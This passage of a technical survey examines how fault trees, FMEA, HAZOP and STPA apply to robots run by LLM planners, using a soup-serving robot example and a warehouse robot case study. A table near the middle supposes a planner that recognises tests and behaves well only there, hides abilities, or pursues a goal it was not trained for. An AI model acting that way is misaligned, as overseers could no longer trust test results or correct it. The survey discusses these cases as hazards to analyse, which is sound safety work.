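Within each type of request, the two models err independently. The overall rate at which both err is still almost five times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their average error rates, because more than half of the planner's omissions occur on requests where the checker is weak.

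Measurements on real models suggest that such overlap is large. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one LLM agent handed its work to another and a program scored both. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Giving one agent a different model reduced the association, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not reliably reduce it further. In one pair from different vendors, the agents failed on 38% and 37% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 23% of the missions with any failure, but both failed on 79%. Some of this overlap comes from the hand-off, since bad work from one agent makes the next agent's task harder. But in a two-out-of-three vote, two workers with the same model also failed together on 83–85% of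 the missions on which either failed.

Models also make similar errors in tests without a hand-off. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the more accurate models agreed more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.

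None of these tests used robot plans, and many of the models are now old, so they can't be used to set β for the soup robot. But they make the 0.1% figure hard to defend without a direct measurement. A short conventional program that looks for a `WAIT` between `SWITCH_OFF` and `POUR` would be a better check for this error, because it doesn't have to interpret the request.

### FMEA and HAZOP on single steps

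Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs forwards. The analyst takes each part or step, lists the ways it can fail, and follows each failure to its effects. Three rows for the original soup plan could be:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Possible detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SWITCH_OFF(stove)` | The knob doesn't turn | The robot's finger slips | The soup keeps heating and the stove stays on | A camera check of the stove's indicator light |
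| `POUR(pot, bowl)` | Soup misses the bowl | The pot slips in the gripper | Hot soup runs over the worktop and floor | The bowl weighs too little at `PICK` |
| `WAIT(300 s)` | The wait is too long for the portion | The planner doesn't know how much soup there is | The soup is scalding at the hand-over | A thermometer, which the robot lacks |

The `WAIT` row records a planning error. An analyst who considered only how the skill itself can fail would list "the timer stops early" or "the timer runs on" and miss the planning error.

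Engineers can check the effects column by causing the failures on purpose. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, did this with a simulated arm that moved a block, controlled by either Llama-3 or a fixed script. The faults included a slipping grip, out-of-date sensor data and targets beyond the arm's reach. Under these faults, each planner completed 33 of 60 runs, and every matched pair of runs had the same outcome. This suggests that developers can keep the hardware rows of an FMEA when they change the planner, although Joy tested only one task, with five runs per setting. Joy also damaged the text of the LLM's plans. A format check stops plans with missing fields or broken syntax before the arm moves, but it would pass `WAIT(300 s)` because it is well formed.

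For the rows that cover the planner itself, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, offer an FMEA table with entries such as "unsound reasoning". The table lists omitted constraints among the causes of unsound reasoning, and contradiction between repeated runs as a warning sign. A developer could generate the soup robot's plan 20 times and compare the versions. This would reveal if the planner sometimes omits the cooling step, but not if it always does.

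HAZOP prompts the analyst with guide words:

| Guide word | Step | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | `SWITCH_OFF(stove)` | What if the robot doesn't switch the stove off? | The hotplate stays on in an empty kitchen |
| More | `WAIT(300 s)` | What if the soup gets more heat than it needs? | The soup boils, and the bowl is too hot to hold |
| Other than | `HAND_OVER(bowl, person)` | What if someone other than the grandmother takes the bowl? | A visiting child pulls at it, and the gripper opens |

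The child does not appear in the fault tree or the FMEA rows. The guide word prompts the analyst to think of such a person, but the analyst may still overlook them.

SHARD adapts HAZOP for software, using the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) redefines these words for the services a robot performs. The first four closely match STPA's types of unsafe control action. The 300 seconds fall clearly under "value", whereas STPA analysts can classify the same error under several types.

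Stamatelatos and colleagues call it bad practice to join the rows of an FMEA into a fault tree. They recommend using the FMEA to check a tree that the analyst has built from the top down. An FMEA may omit causes, and it does not show how the causes it lists combine.

### Scoring failures by their consequences

A fault tree counts a few drops on the wrist and a bowlful in the lap as the same top event. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, grade the consequences instead. They assume that a failure will happen at some point and calculate its impact at each moment of the robot's movement:

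impact = Σ P(part r harms thing e | failure) × S(e, r).

Here r is the robot's body, the object it carries or that object's contents; e is a nearby person or thing; and S is the severity of the harm. The sum covers all pairs of r and e. A motion planner can then accept a longer path in return for a lower impact, for example by carrying hot soup on the side away from a person.

They tested the formula in FailBench, their simulator for robot failures. An arm carried an object over a table along four paths, 60 times per path, and dropped it at a random moment in 25% of the runs. The paths with the lowest and highest predicted impact also had the lowest and highest observed impact. The prediction was close for the lowest (0.24, against an observed 0.27) but far too low for the highest (0.43, against 5.6). With about 15 drops per path, chance could account for part of the gap, and the researchers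 also say their geometric model is too simple.

This work can help with event G, the gripper opening too early, because the injury depends on where the bowl is at that moment. The probability of the failure would have to come from another source, such as a fault tree. The formula covers only harm that follows a failure, so it doesn't apply when a robot hands over scalding soup exactly as planned.

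### Where a tree is stronger than STPA, and where it is weaker

STPA produced the entry "the planner provides `HAND_OVER` while the soup is scalding" and would keep it whatever safeguards the designers add. A tree can compare those safeguards. Suppose the designers drop the checker and fit a thermometer that blocks the hand-over of scalding soup, and that it reads too low once in 1,000 times. The thermometer protects against a bad plan and also against a stuck stove, so every path to the top event now needs a thermometer fault. The probability is roughly

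(0.02 + 0.0001) × 0.001 × 0.101 ≈ 0.000002,

or one scalding in 500,000 meals. An STPA table contains no such figure, and it doesn't show that the thermometer covers two causes while the checker covers one.

The weakness appears when the basic events are all failures of parts or skills. In the original soup accident, every part and skill worked as designed, so a tree with only hardware faults at the bottom would contain no path to it. Stefanakos and colleagues say more generally that fault trees and FMEA focus on component failures and help less with software behaviour and human interaction.

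Defenders of fault trees can reply that the planning error is just another basic event, as P is in the soup tree. The method has long been able to represent such errors. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term "command fault" for a component that works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, such as an arming device that closes early because of a false signal. A correctly executed `HAND_OVER` of scalding soup is a command fault in this sense, caused by whatever issued the command.

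The reply is right about the logic of the method, but it doesn't settle which planning errors the analyst should include. P was easy to write because the designers had already decided that every plan needs a cooling step. Nothing similar limits the harmful steps a planner might add. The NASA handbook discusses the same difficulty with people, and its trees generally leave out errors of commission, in which someone does something inappropriate, because analysts can't bound the possibilities or estimate their probabilities. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a related criticism of hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of robot functions, because open-ended instructions create new behaviour as the robot is used.

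STPA doesn't remove this difficulty, because analysts must still think of the relevant contexts. But it makes them examine every command in the plan, including those that work, and ask what the planner would need to know. Designers could use STPA to find errors such as P, then build fault trees for those with several safeguards.

### Whether a planning error has a stable probability

A switch that sticks once in 10,000 uses will probably do so at a similar rate in most kitchens, but the planner's 2% rate of omitting the cooling step is less likely to hold elsewhere. That rate is an average over the table of requests, 10% of which don't mention heating. In a household where 90% of requests don't mention heating, the same planner, with no change to the software, would omit the cooling step 10% of the time, and both models would fail on 4.1% of requests instead of 0.46%.

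Reliability engineers state an operational profile, the mix of demands that a system meets in use, and any rate applies only to that profile. For AI systems, the rate also applies only to one version. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence stops being valid when the model, prompt or tools change, and that developers must retest the affected parts. An update to the LLM could therefore invalidate the rate.

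An analyst who measured the error rate of each step and combined the rates as if they were independent would get the wrong figure for the whole plan. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the errors of LLM agents are positively correlated from step to step, and reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks get longer.

No fault tree of a robot's LLM planner appears to have been published by December 2026. The nearest work is *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which analyses software in which three LLMs read a web page about a chemical, list its official hazard statements and vote on the result. The researchers wrote the failure logic as they would for a fault tree, with a beta factor for common causes and the possibility that the voter itself fails. Fault trees usually take a single probability for each part from a data sheet. LLMs have no data sheets,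 so the researchers used a range of probabilities for each model, specific to a stated mix of substances in which 20% have one hazard statement and 80% have several.

GPT-5-mini, the best of the three models, made no errors in 90 runs. Its estimated failure probability was 0.05–3.6%, since 90 successes on nine substances can't rule out a low error rate. The vote's calculated failure probability was 3.6–6.2%, lower than the middle model's 8.2–12.6% but no clear improvement on GPT-5-mini alone. A voter that failed 5% of the time would have removed most of the advantage over the middle model.

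These results support the assumption of independent errors more than the studies of paired models do. If errors were independent, the two weaker models should have both failed in about three runs, but there were no such runs. This is weak evidence, because each model's errors came from only a few substances. The vote's only wrong result began with a server error, which the analysis didn't include. The error lost one model's reply, and the two remaining models then had to agree, so a single omission was enough to lose a hazard statement.

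Ranges can also be enough for a design decision about the soup robot. Suppose tests show only that the planner omits the cooling step in 1–10% of plans and that the checker misses 5–50% of those omissions. Then between 0.05% and 5% of all plans omit the step and pass the checker. This hundredfold range is too wide to be useful for predicting injuries, but even its lowest value is five times the 0.01% for the stuck stove, so the designers would know to work on the planning error first.

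## What these methods assume about the controller and its process model

STPA doesn't use error rates, so the unstable 2% in the soup robot's fault tree doesn't affect it. But it assumes that the analyst knows the control actions and feedback paths in advance, can describe how the controller chooses among those actions, and can compare the controller's process model with reality. It also assumes that the design stays the same between analysis and use. Fault trees need a list of basic events, and simply multiplying the probabilities of those events requires them to be independent.

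Few of these assumptions are strict requirements. Leveson and Thomas allow an analysis to begin with a single controller, control action and controlled process, and add the rest as the design develops. But if nobody notices that an assumption is false, the analyst can still fill in every table, and the tables will not accurately describe the robot in the kitchen.

### Control actions known in advance

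Analysts write UCAs by going through the commands in the control structure, so they write none for a command missing from it. The list of commands is short for an aircraft's brakes because engineers designed every one. An LLM planner that writes code can combine functions in ways nobody listed, which is also why *ARGOS* objects to fixed lists of functions. Even a planner limited to the soup robot's skills can put any number into `WAIT` and any object into `HAND_OVER`.

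Designers can restore this assumption by restricting the planner. In *ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for robots that move around and handle objects, the LLM proposes a sequence of skills but cannot command the motors. Other software validates the sequence, then sends out one skill at a time. *RPMS* (2026) also makes the LLM choose each action from a fixed vocabulary. The analyst then knows every kind of command that can reach the robot, although `WAIT(300 s)` would still pass as a valid skill with a valid number. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to consider amounts that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction, which works for waiting times. For `HAND_OVER`, the designers would have to list which objects the robot may give to people, and would lose some of the flexibility they chose an LLM for.

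### A control algorithm that analysts can describe

The STPA Handbook lists three kinds of flaw in a control algorithm: programmers implement the specification wrongly, the specification itself is wrong, or it becomes inadequate as the system changes. All three assume there is a specification. The soup planner's standing instructions specify a little of its behaviour, but most of it comes from numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand, so if a plan omits `SWITCH_OFF`, there is no faulty line of code to find.

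Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, lists unpredictable components and opaque software among the problems of building with LLMs. He still recommends STPA because its developers designed it for losses that occur when every component functions properly. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat the LLM as an unreliable module and look for safeguards elsewhere in the system. One such safeguard is the block on leaving the kitchen while the stove is on, which works even if nobody can explain why the plan omitted `SWITCH_OFF`. This approach works for hazards that a sensor or a simple program can detect, but it can't help with a sleeping grandmother if nothing on the robot detects sleep.

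### Where the process model is

According to Leveson, the variables that conventional software uses to make decisions may contain its process model. Thomas (2024) treats an error like the Mars Polar Lander's as a false process model, in which the craft is already on the ground. An engineer could find the error by comparing the relevant variable with the altitude.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, define an AI controller's process model as the understanding it gained in training, which would place it in the weights. Neither definition is enough for the soup planner. Its training can't have included which room the grandmother is in today, and its prompt doesn't explain how fast soup heats. Its beliefs could be in four places:

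| Place | Example of a wrong belief | Evidence that the planner held it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The standing instructions, written for an older gripper, state that `HAND_OVER` waits for a firm grip | The planner adds a check of the person's grip once the designers correct the sentence |
| Scene description | The grandmother is listed in the bedroom, but she has come into the kitchen | The plan's destination changes when testers change her location in the text |
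| Weights | The planner treats every hob as one that switches itself off, though nothing in its input suggests this | `SWITCH_OFF` is missing under many different wordings, and altering the belief inside the model brings it back |
| Stated reasoning | Before the plan, the planner writes that five minutes will leave the soup lukewarm | The plan changes when testers replace that sentence with its opposite |

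The prompt and the scene description are easy to read, but they don't show what the model believes, because it may ignore some of what they contain. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models and 2,574 edited prompts from two household simulators. The models had to translate an instruction and a scene description into goals for the rest of the robot's software. In one set of prompts, the researchers deleted an object that the task needed and checked whether the output still mentioned it. It did in 8–55% of checks in VirtualHome, depending on the model, and in 3–29% in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are simpler. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are out of date, but the same test works on any planner.

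A mention of the missing object doesn't prove that the model believed it was there, since the instruction often named it. Better evidence came from a task with soap and a washing machine. When the researchers deleted both, models tended to include the washing machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to associations from training, which would mean the false belief is in the weights.

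The same tests produced wrong goals with correct beliefs. Asked to pick up and stroke a cat, one model wrote that there was no cat in the scene, then set the goal of picking up some clothes. Another, asked to turn on an absent washing machine, turned on the shower. The flaw in the cat case was in how the model chose a goal, so an analyst who recorded it as a process-model flaw would try to improve a scene description that was already correct.

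Researchers look for beliefs in the weights with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal activity. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) applied probes to LLMs trained on valid plans. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the probes recovered most kinds of fact well, but not which block was on which. The equivalent fact for the soup robot is whether the pot is on the stove, which determines whether `SWITCH_ON` is safe. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained probes on all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA's language model, for 224 facts about objects and 12 about the current action. Researchers have to choose the facts beforehand, so a probe won't reveal a belief nobody thought to look for. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present. To show that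 the planner uses it, testers would have to alter the model's internal activity and see whether the plan changes.

A model's stated reasoning is the easiest thing to examine, but it can be misleading. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. For example, if a driving model writes that it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when testers edit the tree out of the image. They show mathematically that faithful reasoning must be consistent from observation to action, but that consistent reasoning may not be faithful, because a model can write a consistent explanation but choose the action in another way. In 200 driving scenes, further training often improved the predicted path even when the stated reasoning stayed the same or got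 worse.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) interrupted a robot model after each step of its reasoning and made it act immediately. The more the remaining reasoning matters, the more the early action should differ from the final one. The difference was small even when the model had written no reasoning, so the reasoning seems to have had little effect on those actions. Both studies used models that output motion directly. Written reasoning could matter more to a planner whose output is also text, and the replacement test in the table would measure this.

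Designers can avoid much of the problem by keeping a record of the world outside the LLM. ADM-Planner's memory has a current record for each object, which changes from "assigned" to "grasped" to "delivered" as reports come in, and the LLM can't edit it. An engineer can compare this record with the room. Three gaps remain:

- The record covers only what the designers chose to track. RPMS tracks the robot's location, what it is holding, which containers are open and where each object was last seen. This is enough to check whether an action can run, but it doesn't include how hot the soup is.
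- The LLM's guesses can enter the record. In *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026), an LLM guesses where unseen objects are and the software adds these guesses to its map, to be revised if, say, an apple isn't on the expected table.
- The planner may see only part of the record. ADM-Planner passes on a limited number of objects, ranked by relevance, so the memory could correctly contain a sleeping person whom the planner never hears about.

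### Known feedback paths

An analyst who draws an LLM planner's control structure from its training records may include a feedback path that exists only during training. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) used a language model to write example reasoning for training a robot agent. The model was told whether each past action had succeeded, but was warned that the agent would not have this information during operation.

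Other feedback paths provide information only when the planner requests it. In Shaji and colleagues' household robot, the LLM gets information about its surroundings by calling the Look-Around tool. If the planner wrongly treats its information about the room as complete, it may not call the tool and so may never receive the correction. For such a design, the analyst should treat Look-Around as a control action and consider what happens if the planner doesn't provide it.

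Text feedback can also omit how reliable it is. Gao and colleagues distinguish an attempted grasp from a confirmed one because a gripper can close without securing a cup. If the low-level controller reports "cup grasped" in both cases, the planner can't distinguish them.

STPA's defenders can reply that an arrow in the diagram doesn't guarantee accurate or timely feedback, and that analysts look for inaccurate or late feedback in the loss scenarios. Engineers have also built partial remedies. In *Ego2World* (2026), if the agent hasn't observed a needed object for a set number of steps, it goes to look again before acting. *ViPlan* (2025) has a vision-language model answer questions about the scene after an action, and flags any answer that differs from the action's expected effect.

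Correct feedback can still fail to change the planner's output. Chakraborty and colleagues gave models a scene unrelated to the task, told them which objects in their answers didn't exist, and asked for a revision. Qwen-14B's output still mentioned missing objects in 42% of checks, down from 71%. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) argues that methods for improving such agents focus on choosing actions and often neglect to keep the agents' beliefs accurate as the surroundings change. The handbook has a category for this problem, in which the controller receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it.

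### A design that stays the same

Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, as the accident at Moerdijk followed a change of catalyst. An LLM planner changes whenever its supplier releases a new version or the designers edit the prompt. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies the same hazard in an LLM-based analysis tool, whose governing instructions can change between runs.

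Hong and colleagues respond by including the change in the analysis. In their example, a chatbot recommends hiking trails, and the data scientists who maintain it are controllers. Replacing the LLM or rewriting its prompt is a control action, which can come too early or too late. An upgrade comes too early if the team trusts the new model without checking how it works with the rest of the system. For the soup robot, a similar UCA would be "the maintenance team installs a new LLM before testing whether its plans still switch off the stove".

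This covers changes that the team makes, but not a supplier's unannounced updates to a hosted model. For those, the designers would need a fixed version or a daily test. Gao and colleagues recommend validating new weights before release and separating release from activation on a robot. That gives the maintenance team a point at which to repeat the analysis.

### Basic events that are listed and independent

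Fault trees suit component failures better than planning errors, because planning error rates vary between households and similar models tend to make the same errors. Using a checker from another vendor wouldn't prevent shared errors if it reads the same scene description as the planner. If that description wrongly lists the grandmother as awake, even a checker that makes no mistakes of its own would approve the hand-over.

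Defenders can again add the shared cause to the tree as a basic event, but someone has to notice the shared input first. The arrows in a control structure are a good place to look for it. Leveson's account of the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal shows how shared causes can weaken several safeguards at once. Inadequate maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined the plant's many layers of protection, and staff had turned some of them off, including refrigeration.

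### The comparison with human controllers

STPA, however, has always dealt with controllers whose beliefs are hidden. Nobody has an executable model of a pilot, but pilots appear in control structures. For human controllers, Leveson and Thomas call the process model a mental model, and the control algorithm consists of procedures and decision rules. The analyst starts from the controller's responsibilities. For example, a flight crew that must switch off a faulty brake computer needs to know that it is faulty, so the design must include a fault warning. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the warning appears, but the crew leaves the computer on because their procedures don't include switching it off. The analyst can find a missing warning or a missing step in the procedures without knowing what the crew believes.

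This part of the analogy holds for LLM planners, because the task requires a soup thermometer whoever or whatever does the planning. Barrett and colleagues add that humans and AI systems both depend on large neural networks that outsiders can't easily interpret, and that both can deceive. They also warn that AI may differ in its speed and in how far deception can spread.

The analogy is weaker when the wording changes. A person who reads "pail" in one place and "bucket" in another understands that both words refer to the same object. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced object names in the scene description with synonyms. In one example, the model put the detergent in the "pail" and then placed the "bucket" next to the basin. The scene description listed only the pail, so software that matches names exactly would not find the bucket. GPT-4o returned to the original names in 27% of VirtualHome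 checks but in no BEHAVIOR checks, so the effect also depends on the kind of task. An analysis of responsibilities describes what the planner should know, but doesn't predict that a synonym will change the plan.

The analogy also fails when a new version of the planner replaces the old one. An operator's mental model is much the same after a holiday, but an overnight update may change the planner's process model while its name and place in the diagram stay the same. Employers replace operators too, but new operators usually have a qualification and work under supervision at first. The planner's equivalent is a set of tests it must pass before it controls a robot.

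An LLM is easier to study than a person in one way. Testers can give a planner the same kitchen scenario a thousand times and change one word, and the planner won't remember earlier runs, whereas a human operator would remember them and soon guess the purpose of the test. Analysts of LLM planners can therefore use experiments where analysts of human work rely on interviews and simulators.

### False beliefs about the planner

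The planner's designers also have a process model, and theirs includes the planner. Barrett and colleagues built a catalogue of causes for this situation, in which a human controls a system that contains AI. They went through each part of the control loop and asked how the characteristics of AI could make it fail. AI controllers are outside its scope, so it doesn't directly describe the planner's own beliefs. Its six process-model flaws can be applied one level up, to the people who design and supervise the soup robot:

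| What the designers wrongly believe | Cause in the catalogue | Possible case in the soup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded what they wanted | The reward measured something slightly different | The reward was for completed deliveries, so the planner avoids waiting for soup to cool |
| The planner pursues the goal it was trained for | Another goal formed in training, and tests didn't separate the two | The planner learned to empty the pot, which looked the same as feeding people |
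| Good behaviour in tests will continue | The AI recognises tests and behaves well only there | The planner adds a cooling step only when the request looks like a test |
| The planner can do less than it really can | New abilities appeared, or the AI hid them | It combines skills to open a cupboard that the designers thought was out of reach |
| The planner can do more than it really can | The designers relied on an ability it lacks | They left out the thermometer because they expected it to judge the waiting time |
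| The robot works in conditions like those of its tests | Conditions changed and monitoring didn't detect it | Tests used family-sized pots, but customers heat single portions |

An analyst should probably start with the last two rows, because they explain the original soup accident without assuming a hidden goal. The handbook's causes, such as missing feedback, then cover the planner's own errors.

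Barrett and colleagues tried the catalogue on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats, and found that many of the entries applied. They didn't compare the catalogue with other frameworks. It can prompt an analyst's thinking, but nobody has measured whether it helps analysts find more hazards.

### RL-STPA: finding loss scenarios by experiment

If a controller's reasoning is hidden, analysts can disturb its surroundings and observe what it does. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt STPA in this way for reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The trained network, called a policy, turns observations directly into actions. It has no written steps, and examining every possible observation with every action would take too much computation. The adapted method has seven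 steps:

1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
2. Divide the mission into subtasks, mainly by phase. This replaces the control structure.
3. Train the policy on the whole mission, then test it on each subtask separately.
4. Identify the UCAs in each subtask.
5. Look for loss scenarios by adding disturbances, such as sensor noise, slow motors or wind.
6. Turn the results into operating limits and changes to the training.
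7. Retrain the policy and repeat from step 2 until it meets the requirements.

The test case was a small simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The researchers trained it for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, based on 20 flights per setting:

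| Wind speed | Flights that got past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded. In the easiest setting, a single tree in still air, every flight succeeded. The drone still broke the 0.25-metre limit, a hazard that the success rate alone would not have revealed.

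The researchers attribute most failures to an unsafe control action in which the policy avoids the obstacle with too little force, although in a 9 m/s wind it also used too much. They list this under "stopped too soon, applied too long", whereas Leveson and Thomas would class a wrong amount as a form of providing the command. The action doesn't fit these categories well because observers use "obstacle avoidance" to describe part of a flight, and the policy sends no such command.

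Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. That conclusion is generous, because one flight in 20 failed at that speed. Even if all 20 had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To improve the policy, they added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they haven't published the results of the retraining. They also didn't compare the procedure with ordinary testing, and a simple wind test would have found the fall to 55%. The study shows that engineers can carry out most of the procedure, but not that it finds more than other tests would.

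Much of this method could carry over to LLM planners. An LLM planner is easier to analyse in one respect, because its plan already consists of named steps and doesn't have to be divided into phases. Testers could disturb the soup planner by removing the bowl from the scene description, delaying a success report or calling the stove a hob. The HEAL experiments did something similar, but didn't start from a list of losses and hazards.

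Operating limits are harder to transfer to LLM planners. Good results in wind of 4.5 m/s are some evidence about 3 m/s, but requests can't be placed on a scale like wind speed. Safe plans for "warm the soup" and "heat the soup" therefore give little assurance about "bring Grandma her soup". Designers who use another company's LLM can also rarely retrain it, so they would have to change the prompt, the skills or the safeguards instead.

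### Whether an analysis can be complete

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find every loss scenario, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis that is sure to. A full table, such as the soup robot's 2,048-cell table, is complete only for the variables the analyst listed. Proving that nothing is missing would require a complete list of what matters in a real kitchen, which can't be established by proof.

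Control structures usually leave out physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread, as Leveson and Thomas explain. A tea towel beside the hotplate neither sends nor receives commands, so it doesn't appear in the soup robot's diagram, though `SWITCH_ON` could set it alight. The analyst can still include the towel as a context for `SWITCH_ON`, but nothing in the diagram would prompt them to.

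Two teams working separately can estimate how many unsafe control actions (UCAs) they have both missed. If one team finds 20 UCAs and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists, the first team has found 80% of the second team's UCAs. If the searches were independent, the first team should also have found about 80% of all UCAs, which puts the total at about 20 / 0.8 = 25. Together the teams found 23, so about two remain. But contexts that one team overlooks are often hard for the other to think of too, just as a planner and its checker can fail on the same requests, and the true number missed is then higher than the estimate.

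Since some gaps will remain, Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind an analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have given such a warning. The soup robot's software could pause and ask for help when a scene contains something the analysis didn't cover, such as a second person in the bedroom. But it won't pause for changes the robot can't detect, such as a child in the corridor whom its cameras miss.

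## Case studies of AI-driven robots and aircraft

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an STPA or a fault tree of a robot whose planner is a language model, though some work comes close. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, an LLM examines single commands to such a robot, not the robot itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* and a study by Hong and colleagues apply STPA to systems that contain an LLM, but those systems are software only. Senczyszyn and colleagues studied a simulated drone that has no language model.

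The closest evidence therefore comes from other machines: warehouse robots, a robot that supports patients, a factory picking arm and an uncrewed aircraft. Their engineers faced some of the same problems, including learned components that nobody can fully specify and people who act at the wrong moment.

### Warehouse robots at Amazon

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes an STPA of robots that carry stock between storage and picking stations. Negri heads a robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics and presented the work at MIT in March 2026. The robots drive among people at up to 2 m/s and have no LLM planner. A neural network combines laser and camera data into a picture of the surroundings, a path planner chooses the route, and a motion controller drives and stops the robot.

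The analysis lists three losses: injury or death of a worker, damage to the warehouse, and downtime. It also lists three hazards: the robot touches or comes very close to a person, it moves fast near a person, or it is in a restricted zone or can't move. The third hazard includes immobility for the same purpose as H-4 in the soup analysis.

Negri lists nine unsafe control actions (UCAs), nine selected causal scenarios (which the handbook calls loss scenarios) and eight safety requirements. The table shows which scenarios and requirements Negri links to each UCA. It omits one requirement that applies to all nine UCAs, which is to give operators live performance figures and investigate any drop of more than 5% within 24 hours.

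| Unsafe control action | Causes | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: no stop for a person within braking distance | A passing robot blocks the laser; unfamiliar yellow vests; a weakening laser signal; new lighting | Stop within 100 ms; detect 98% of hazards; cope with the loss of one type of sensor; acknowledge safety commands |
| UCA-2: the stop comes too late | Too many robots; a crowded scene | Stop within 100 ms; acknowledge safety commands |
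| UCA-3: the robot stays stopped with nobody there | None | 95% of safety interventions work |
| UCA-4: the robot sets off while a person is still close | None | 95% of safety interventions work |
| UCA-5: the robot doesn't slow down near a person | None | Slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 s if the AI or a sensor degrades |
| UCA-6: the robot slows down too little | None | Slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 s if the AI or a sensor degrades |
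| UCA-7: no new route when the path enters a restricted zone | A lost emergency stop | None |
| UCA-8: the picture of the surroundings is out of date | Two kinds of error in the robot's estimate of its position | Keep the position error below 0.2 m |
| UCA-9: the picture is wrong but the AI is confident | Yellow vests; a weakening laser signal; new lighting | Detect 98% of hazards; cope with the loss of one type of sensor |

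Six of the nine scenarios involve a false process model. In one, the warehouse lighting changes colour, and over three months the AI's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without any part failing or any alarm going off. In another, no part fails either, but workers wear yellow vests that don't match the training data.

Negri contrasts these flaws with hardware failures, but two of the six start with a degrading or drifting sensor, which an FMEA of the sensors could also find. Negri also considers UCA-8 and UCA-9, a late update and a wrong one, hard to find with traditional FMEA, but SHARD's guide words "late" and "value" cover them.

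#### Too many robots in one zone

In the scenario with too many robots, every component works, but 50 robots share a zone designed for 20. The delay before a robot reacts rises from 22 to 180 ms. At 2 m/s, the robot therefore travels

2 m/s × (0.180 − 0.022) s ≈ 0.32 m

further before it reacts. If engineers calculated the stopping distance with the shorter delay, the robot would hit a person standing 0.3 m beyond the expected stopping point. The extra distance would be only 0.16 m at 1 m/s, the speed that Negri wants as the limit within 2 m of a person. But the existing robot has no rule for slowing down near people, so UCA-5 makes UCA-2 more dangerous.

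Limiting the number of robots is the obvious remedy, but none of the eight requirements would enforce Negri's maximum of 40 per zone, which 50 robots already exceed. The requirement to stop within 100 ms may not help either, because the time is measured from when the robot detects a person. Negri attributes the delay in UCA-2 to the AI, so much of it could occur before detection. This may explain why Negri counts the existing motion controller as meeting the requirement, despite a scenario with a delay of 180 ms.

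#### Errors in the tracing

The links from Negri's requirements back to the losses are wrong in several places. In one scenario, radio interference blocks an emergency stop, and the robot doesn't detect that it has missed a command. Negri lists this as a cause of UCA-7, the missing new route, although the robot would instead fail to stop. The remedy is for the robot to acknowledge every safety command, which Negri correctly links to UCA-1 and UCA-2.

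The wording of UCA-1 may have contributed to the error. Its context is that a person is within braking distance and either the AI's picture of the world has a gap or its input is unlike its training data. Under the handbook's rules, only the person belongs in the context, because the other conditions are causes. With those causes included, the UCA excludes cases where a stop command is lost in transmission.

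Correcting this mistake by moving the lost emergency stop to where it belongs leaves UCA-7 with no cause, so nothing explains why the robot's map might be out of date. Its only requirement is the general monitoring, and an investigation within 24 hours won't stop a robot already driving into a restricted zone. In a summary table, Negri also moves UCA-8 and UCA-9 from the hazard of hitting a person to the hazard of being stuck or in a restricted zone. The scenarios are only a selection, so the four UCAs without causes may have some in the full analysis.

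#### A design without test results

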